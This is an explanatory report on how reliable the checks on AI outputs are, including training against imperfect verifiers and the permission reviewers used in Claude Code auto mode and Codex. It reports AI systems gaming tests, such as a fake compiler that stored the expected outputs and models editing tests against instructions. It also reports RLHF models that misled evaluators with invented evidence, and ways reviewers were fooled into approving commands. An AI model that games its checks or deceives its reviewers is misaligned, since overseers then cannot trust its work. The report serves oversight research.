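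A program's speed is harder to measure, because the same program takes slightly different times on different runs. This matters a lot when a system keeps the best of many candidates. If it times 1,000 equally fast versions and each measurement is typically off by 1%, the apparent winner will look about 3% faster than the rest by luck. Timing the winner again and ignoring the first result removes most of this error, but the new result applies only to the machine and inputs used in the test. The score also leaves out qualities nobody chose to measure, such as whether another engineer could maintain the program.

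In a laboratory, noise is often worse, and each check takes longer and costs more. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 compounds, ten of which work. A test passes nine of those ten, but it also passes 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 compounds. Of the 59 compounds that pass, only nine work, or about 15%. This is the formula from the start of the report with a bad share of 99%. When good candidates are rare, even a fairly accurate test can pass mostly bad ones.

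Repeating the test on those 59 and keeping only the ones that pass again would raise the share that work to about three-quarters, if the errors are random. If an impurity caused the false positives, a different kind of test would be more useful than a repeat. Even if the result holds up, it may be only about cells in a dish, when the funders wanted to know about patients.

Comparing forecasts with what happened is an excellent check, but it takes time and each case gives very little information. If a system puts the chance of an event at 80% and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. To tell a system whose "80%" events happen 80% of the time from one whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time, you need about 80 resolved forecasts at that level. At one a month, that would take nearly seven years, and the company would have replaced the model long before then.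 A system that forecasts hundreds of deliveries a day could collect the same evidence in less than a day. So this check works well for frequent, short-term forecasts and badly for the rare decisions where a wrong forecast would do the most harm. People also have to agree in advance on what counts as the event happening.

### Cited sources

Checking that a cited paper exists mostly means looking it up, but the people who approve papers for publication often don't. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. In one education journal, the editors themselves published an opinion piece in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles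 or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it about six months later.

An automatic search would catch most of these fake references, but it needs a very low false-block rate. Suppose papers have 30 references on average and each affected paper has one fake. Then about one reference in 8,300 is fake. If the search fails to find one real reference in 1,000, perhaps because of an abbreviated title, it will raise about eight false alarms for every fake. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabricated references from formatting differences. For a journal, a false alarm requires only a short email to the author, so the check is probably still worth running on every paper.

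The audit's figures don't cover whether a real source supports the claim. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website that tracks these problems listed them as open, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" only means he doesn't know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A program could have confirmed that the page existed and contained the word "open", but somebody had to know what the word meant there to find the mistake.

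This is much like comparing a Lean statement with a paper. Ordinary prose is usually less precise than mathematics, so people and models will probably make more mistakes here.

A source can also support a claim and still be unreliable. In April 2026, a psychology journal published a survey of 1,923 adults about how generative AI affects their confidence at work, and *Time* and other outlets covered it. The journal later retracted the paper because its author refused to share the data. An article that quoted the survey accurately would have passed checks that the source existed and that it supported the claim. Software can look for retractions, but only after somebody has found the problem.

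### The domains compared

The automated checks that give the clearest results often still require a person to answer a short but difficult question, such as whether a formal statement means what the paper says.

| Domain | What a pass establishes | Main blind spot | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | A mistranslated or weakened statement | Whether the statement and its definitions say what people meant, and whether the axioms are acceptable |
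| Software tests | The program met the tests' requirements on the inputs they tried | Untested behaviour, and requirements nobody specified | Whether the tests are fair and sufficient, and whether the code is fit to keep |
| Answer keys | The answer matches the stored one | A wrong key, or a right answer reached by a bad method | Which side is wrong when they disagree |
| Running and timing a program | The program scored well on these inputs and this machine | Lucky measurements, and qualities missing from the score | Whether the score reflects what users need |
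| Laboratory experiments | The effect appeared under the test conditions | False positives when few candidates are good | Whether the result carries over to the real use |
| Forecasts | The event happened or it didn't | One outcome says little about the forecaster | What counts as the event, and whether there is time to wait |
| Looking up sources | The cited work exists | A real source that doesn't support the claim | What the source says, and whether to believe it |

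## What happens when an AI system is optimised to pass the check?

A check that stops 95% of bad outputs is useful on ordinary work, but a pass is less trustworthy when an AI system is optimised to get one. AI systems often keep trying until something passes, and with enough attempts a bad output can get through by luck. Developers also train systems on which of their attempts passed, which can teach them to make the mistakes that the check misses.

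### Trying until something passes

Suppose only 1% of a system's attempts at a hard problem are correct, and the check stops 95% of the wrong ones and never blocks a correct one. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 10 correct ones pass, but so do about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. If the check stopped 99.9% of the wrong attempts, about one would pass, and about 91% of the accepted answers would be correct.

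The weaker check misses 50 times as many wrong answers, even though the two catch rates look similar. As a rule of thumb, most accepted answers to a hard problem are correct only if the check's miss rate is lower than the system's success rate.

The user usually can't tell, because she sees only the answer that passed. In this example, the system makes about 17 attempts for every one that passes the weaker check. Even if it can't solve the problem at all, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer past that check in 50 attempts, provided the check's misses are random. Knowing how many attempts came before the one on her screen would help a reviewer.

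Checks don't usually miss errors at random. A system that repeats the same mistake will probably get the same verdict, so retrying may help it less than it would if misses were random. But a system that learns from each failure may benefit more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a deliberate search for wrong fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The search succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

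### How training lowers the catch rate

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Most open reasoning models now depend on it, according to Gupta and Joshi. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. An automated check gives each answer a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so those two are above average and the other six are below.
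4. The program adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

A wrong answer that passes gets the same score as a correct one. In the hard problem above, about five in six passing answers are wrong, so most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong.

In an idealised case, the check always misses the same kinds of wrong answer and training favours all passing answers equally. The failing answers gradually disappear, while the ratio of correct to wrong among the passing ones stays the same. The model ends up passing every time and being correct 17% of the time, up from 1%. The catch rate falls from 95% to zero, because the model now makes only the mistakes that the check misses. The model also stops improving, because when every answer passes, none scores above average.

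Random errors do much less harm, because a model can't learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that their effect depends on how much more often correct answers pass the check than wrong ones. If correct answers pass more often, the errors mostly just slow learning. If both pass equally often, training favours neither, and if wrong answers pass more often, the model gets worse.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed. One model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though c − b was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't account for every case.

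### When the errors have a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a check that was always right and added one fault at a time. In one version, the check also accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

The choice of word made a large difference to the score. Gupta and Joshi report that training with the correct check led to a score of 85.6%. When the check accepted anything containing "Certainly", the score levelled off at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. Training had reinforced a whole way of answering along with the word. With "Certainly", the model usually added the word and then worked out the sum properly, whereas with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the result.

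In another version, the check accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about training step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Egashira and colleagues then made the check stricter by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The stricter check caught a larger share of wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Comparing catch rates before training is therefore not enough to choose the safest check to train against.

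Wrongly rejecting good answers was less harmful. When the check rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

These were simple sums with planted faults, but similar failures have happened with ordinary checks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against a model judge ended up producing just a stock opening phrase in 94% of its outputs. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, when researchers trained a model on overly lenient programming tests, its training score was inflated but its accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. The wrong answers that passed didn't become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the model never learned to exploit the tests' leniency.

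The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most used mathematics problems, and none trained agents on long tasks.

A catch rate can also fall without any training against the check, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model judge's catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models produced the answers. If the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong, the judge would miss 16 of the weaker model's wrong answers and about 17 of the stronger one's, so the user would receive about as many wrong answers even though the stronger model makes less than half as many mistakes.

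### Coding agents and the tests they can see

A coding agent can also optimise for a check during a single task, by editing a program until its tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing those tests overstates the program's quality. Its 30 tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests covered the same features in combination, without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

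Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. In a comparison of three ways of searching for a solution, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

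In one run, an agent asked to write a compiler first wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a fake that stored the expected results of the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the fake because its rule was to keep the version with the highest visible score. No further training was needed for this to happen.

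Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. That label probably overstates the role of optimising for the tests, because combining features is also harder. When they added visible tests of combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback on it, and to do little when the work is beyond its ability. Either way, the visible score was a poor guide to whether the program was ready to use.

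Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more cleanly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, for instance by altering one expected value. They told eight models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. No model could pass without breaking those instructions, so the pass rate measured how often the models cheated.

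On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On 103 shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the versions with one altered value. Some models mainly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that treated the tested cases as special cases. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of the SWE-bench tasks, they found only 42% to 65% of it. They missed some because the agent had given a plausible reason, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

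More capable models generally cheated more in this study, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In SpecBench, weaker models had the larger gaps. The two results are compatible because a weak model can fail hidden tests through lack of skill, while getting past an impossible test takes some skill. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not be a good guide to current models, but anyone can run the same test on a new model.

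In Sion and April's main experiment on separate verifiers, the builder passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs. In a pilot with 20 short standard tasks, it failed the hidden tests once, on a task where those tests required something the specification left open.

The services in Sion and April's study were small, their specifications were precise, and the builder had at most five rounds of revision. SpecBench's gaps were also smaller on small programs, so the two studies are compatible. Sion and April think a strong builder and a precise specification may have prevented the problem.

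### Training on human approval

Human approval can become a target in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Anything that makes a wrong answer look right to the raters can therefore earn a reward.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimising a model for human approval makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

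Training the model raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 on the programs, but hardly improved correctness. In one version of the question task, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate after training was 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

After training, the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

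Wen and colleagues did not train the programming model on human ratings. In a pilot, they had noticed that evaluators typically tried only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. Training against this weak automated check was enough to produce programs that misled people who checked in much the same way.

These were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures probably don't apply today. More recent evidence comes mainly from studies that use models as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which developers trained models against a judge that reasons before it decides. The trained models also learned to fool the separate, supposedly more reliable judge that the researchers used to measure success.

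Mitchell and colleagues fear that training on tired users' approvals could create a feedback loop. They want developers to audit approvals before training on them, using an independent measure of how well people are checking. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Approval can also mislead even if the AI isn't trained on it. A manager who keeps asking for new drafts of a strategy memo until one convinces her is selecting for convincing memos. If bad drafts often convince her and good ones are rare, the one she accepts will probably be bad.

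### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the model. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored ordinary performance and stopped the cheating that depended on editing, but not the other kinds.

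When a program fails, Sion and April's verifier returns a counterexample: the input, what the program did, and the requirement it broke. It doesn't reveal the test code or suggest a fix, so the builder can correct the fault without learning exactly what else the verifier will test. The verifier then reruns the whole set of tests, in case the builder fixed only that one example. This takes extra tokens, and we can't tell how well it prevents builders from gaming the tests, because the builder in the study didn't game them.

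Even hidden tests become less reliable if a builder can keep resubmitting. If the tests stop 95% of wrong programs and miss the rest at random, a builder that submits ten different wrong programs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Sion and April allowed three rounds of counterexamples. A company could also write new tests for the final decision, but these cost money and can be wrong too.

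It also makes sense to keep the release check out of training. If a company trains a model against the same check that it uses to approve the model's work, a pass may show only that the model has learned to satisfy the check, not that the work is good. The drawback is that the company can't use one of its best checks to improve the model.

Even occasional use of a reliable check helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the correct check at every tenth step mostly prevented scores from levelling off too early, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step. In most cases, the models still learned to trigger the faulty check's errors, so its results remained useless.

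Developers can also run a separate check during training. If the training score keeps rising while the score on the separate check stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting a fault in the training check. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both scores, along with the training check's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Developers can also repair faults in a check as they find them. One team retrained a model judge on examples that had fooled it, which cut the average number of wrong answers it accepted during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search found inputs that still fooled the judge up to 31% of the time. Repairs to ordinary tests can be very cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

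In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the training calculation for the check's error rates. They estimate how often the check wrongly rejects good answers by sending a sample of its rejections to a second check. The adjustment improved results in their tests, but nobody has tried it on wrong answers that a model can learn to get past the check.

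Agents also cheat less if they can stop and ask for help. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for a person, the cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Having the option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and in real use somebody would have to answer the flags. But when a test contradicts the description, someone has to decide which is right, because the agent can't find out by rerunning the test.

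## Can AI models take over or assist the review?

A model can decide in a person's place, as auto mode does in Claude Code, or it can advise a person who still makes the decision, for example by pointing out possible flaws. If the model decides alone, its mistakes take effect immediately. A person who is only advised by the model may catch its mistakes but may also follow bad advice.

### How auto mode decides

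Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent proposes a command that deletes branches from the company's shared server. Auto mode handles the command in four steps:

1. Permission rules apply first. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a rule that denies an action still blocks it, and a rule that requires a prompt still produces one. Narrow allow rules also work as usual, but auto mode ignores any that would let the agent run whatever code it likes.
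2. Some actions go ahead without review. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where version control lets the developer inspect the changes later.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
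4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the user takes over again, but a scripted run has no user to ask, so it stops.

The classifier should block the branch deletion, because it is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

The default policy has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or disrupt other people's work. A clear request from the user can justify some of these actions. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

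The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the files and web pages because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to take over the agent. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it. On Anthropic's test of actions that went too far, the classifier did worse when it also received the explanations, files and web pages. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

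However, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

The engineering post from March 2026 gives error rates for the first pass alone and for both passes together:

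| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Generated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, and the third from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The middle column comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

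The second pass more than doubles the miss rate, but it makes auto mode usable. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first pass alone would block about 17, close to the 20 blocks that would end auto mode. Both passes together would block about one.

You can't judge the classifier by how often it blocks something, much as you can't tell much about a human reviewer from an approval rate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic marketing article, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could explain that figure, because at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

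Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but part of that improvement could come from fixing the cases Anthropic had seen. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. If the original miss rate on these unseen attacks was also 12%, it would now be about 8%, so most of the gain probably carries over to new attacks of the same kind.

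Among flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because each share depends on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 50 of them with serious harm, and the system flagged all of those. If it flagged 800 manual sessions in total and 2,000 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though auto mode was no safer. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

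The model that graded the harm may also miss the same kinds of harm that the classifier misses, and would then undercount what auto mode let through. Having people grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, would deal with both problems.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. When the agent asks to do something outside it, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

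*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

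The reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. In a sample of real requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1%. The 0.9% it blocked weren't necessarily mistakes, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer, unlike Anthropic's classifier, usually receives what the agent has read and told the user. It can also look up missing facts. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect any system of this kind to offer guarantees. The reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox, so the files and credentials a company leaves there matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy. OpenAI advises companies that get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox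 rather than make the reviewer more lenient.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no approval step, so auto mode had almost no attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because 19.03% of the attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it. Auto-review therefore appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

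### What a model's verdict rests on

To approve an action, a model judge has to work out what the action would do, whether the policy forbids it, and whether the user agreed to it. The policy is written down, so people can inspect and debate it. To judge the action's effects and the user's agreement, the model relies on its own knowledge and whatever evidence it receives, and most of the errors researchers have traced come from these two judgments.

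In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the pull request's history. The user could easily have said whether she agreed to that, because she knows what she meant.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly.

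The classifier did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did review, blocking 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. But a better classifier may not help much when a request is this vague, because only the user has the missing information and the agent needs to ask her for it.

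In other cases, the judge knows what the user wants but not what the command will do. A common command, "make clean", deletes whatever a file in the project specifies, which may be temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver who reads only the command, whether a model or a person looking at a permission prompt, has to treat both cases the same way.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding on it:

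1. It saves a copy of the workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access.
2. It records the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote something important. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so the 62.7% isn't the error rate of the product Anthropic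 sells.

Their more useful comparison kept the judge the same and changed its evidence. This was in a simpler set-up outside Claude Code:

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

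The judge could tell harmful commands from harmless ones when it saw their observed effects, but otherwise it prevented harm mostly by blocking commands indiscriminately. A weaker judge also blocked far fewer harmless commands when it had the report, but it didn't prevent more harm, so the evidence helps only a model that can interpret it. OpenAI similarly found that its AI code reviewer caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code.

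Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the benchmark with the harmless twins. Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, such as an email that a command has already sent. But the report typically takes only about three seconds per command, roughly the time the judge takes without it. A person approving commands would probably benefit from the report too, although Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

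Irrelevant details can also sway a model judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2023 research by Zheng and colleagues in which model judges agreed well with people overall but favoured answers because of their position, their length, or the fact that the judge had written them. The more recent experiment on medical images, in which each of six models was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, suggests that models still favour their own work. This bias could affect auto mode, because in March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also lists as one of two models that could do the agent's work. Hiding the agent's explanations should prevent a familiar style of argument from swaying the classifier, but it won't help if both copies of the model misunderstand a command in the same way.

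The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wrote in August that he wanted more independent confirmation of its safety. Some of Anthropic's customers are also cautious. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who still checks each action himself when Claude works on production systems, and engineers at two other companies who don't let Claude contact other people without their approval.

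### Models that help a person decide

A person can keep the decision and still use a model to argue for an answer, criticise it, or argue against another model. The hope is that this help will let people judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

Researchers have compared *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge who knows less asks it questions, with *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments by Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024, with both people and models as judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. In Michael and colleagues' study, many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which the other side can point out in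 a debate.

Someone who asks a chatbot to justify its answer hears only one side, like the judge in consultancy. She is probably better off than the judges in these experiments, since a chatbot is often right much more than half the time and nobody has told it to defend a wrong answer. But when it is wrong, it will usually still argue for its answer, and there is no opposing debater to tell her what it left out.

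Critiques have a clearer benefit than explanations. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing. Critiques may help more because they give people something specific to check, instead of reasons to stop checking as explanations do. If so, critiques probably have the same weakness as the mammography tool, which made readers more likely to miss the cancers it hadn't marked. Reviewers may be less careful with the parts of a document that the critique doesn't mention.

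The most recent figures come from simulations in which the judge is also a model. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, one model (the prover) answers a multiple-choice question, and a second model, usually weaker, questions it and then accepts or rejects the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set from which the runs used 513 questions. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

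| Prover and judge | Questions | First answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76% | 67% | 15% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 25% | 32% | 15% |
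| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 73% | 37% | 59% |

On the easier questions, a weaker judge picked out the better answers, but it also rejected a third or more of the right ones. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and the answers it accepted were slightly less accurate than Sonnet's answers overall. Asking questions doesn't seem to help a judge that can't evaluate the replies. The fourth pair did much better, but both of its models are different, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the judge.

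Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told to be convincing and that the judge was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, although there were only 47 honest mistakes. This is probably because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where the judge is also weak, while the deliberate ones included easy questions. A judge that rejects most deliberately wrong answers may therefore still miss many honest mistakes.

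These simulations leave out human attention and fatigue, so they can't tell us how well people would do in the judge's place.

### Checking a claim one detail at a time

A person could ask the model for specific details and check those, instead of deciding whether its argument is convincing. Zhang and colleagues work out when these checks justify accepting a claim. Their method comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier*. Here the model is the prover and a person with limited time is the verifier.

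Suppose a model has drawn up a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. She picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if the check fails, and otherwise repeats the process with another random requirement until she has enough evidence to accept it.

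Let *d* be the smallest chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *h* the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − hd, and passes *n* checks with a probability of at most

(1 − hd)ⁿ

The organiser decides in advance how much risk she will accept, say 5%, and keeps checking until the risk is below that level. Only passed checks count, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the model says or on how honest or persuasive it is.

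The method has demanding conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and must stay the same during the review. If the model changes its answer, the review starts again.
- Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.
- The person must have a known minimum chance of doing each check correctly, even if the model presents its answers confusingly.
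- The required number of checks must fit within the time and attention she has.

To avoid rejecting too many true claims, the model must also reliably supply the details she asks for.

The fourth condition rules out the organiser's schedule if it is long. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on the conflict. If she does 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to get the risk of missing it below 5%. She would also probably reject a correct schedule before finishing that many checks, because she rejects it the first time she wrongly thinks she has found a conflict. She would be better off having a program compare all the times.

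If she can tolerate a few conflicts, the task is much easier. A schedule that breaks at least five of the 100 requirements has at least a 5% chance of failing each correctly performed check, so 66 passed checks are enough to rule it out at the same level of risk. Random checks are therefore better suited to claims such as "this ledger is nearly all correct" than to claims such as "this ledger has no errors".

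The method works best when one small check can expose an error anywhere in the work. For example, if a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can test the result with Freivalds' check, a random test that is much shorter than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with one full multiplication, for the same total effort. They assumed that the person would do each short check correctly about 99% of the time and the full multiplication about 94% of the time. The short checks gave better protection against wrong answers, with a risk of accepting one of at most 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication. But they rejected slightly more right answers, which had at least a 91% chance of passing the short checks and a 94% chance of passing the full multiplication.

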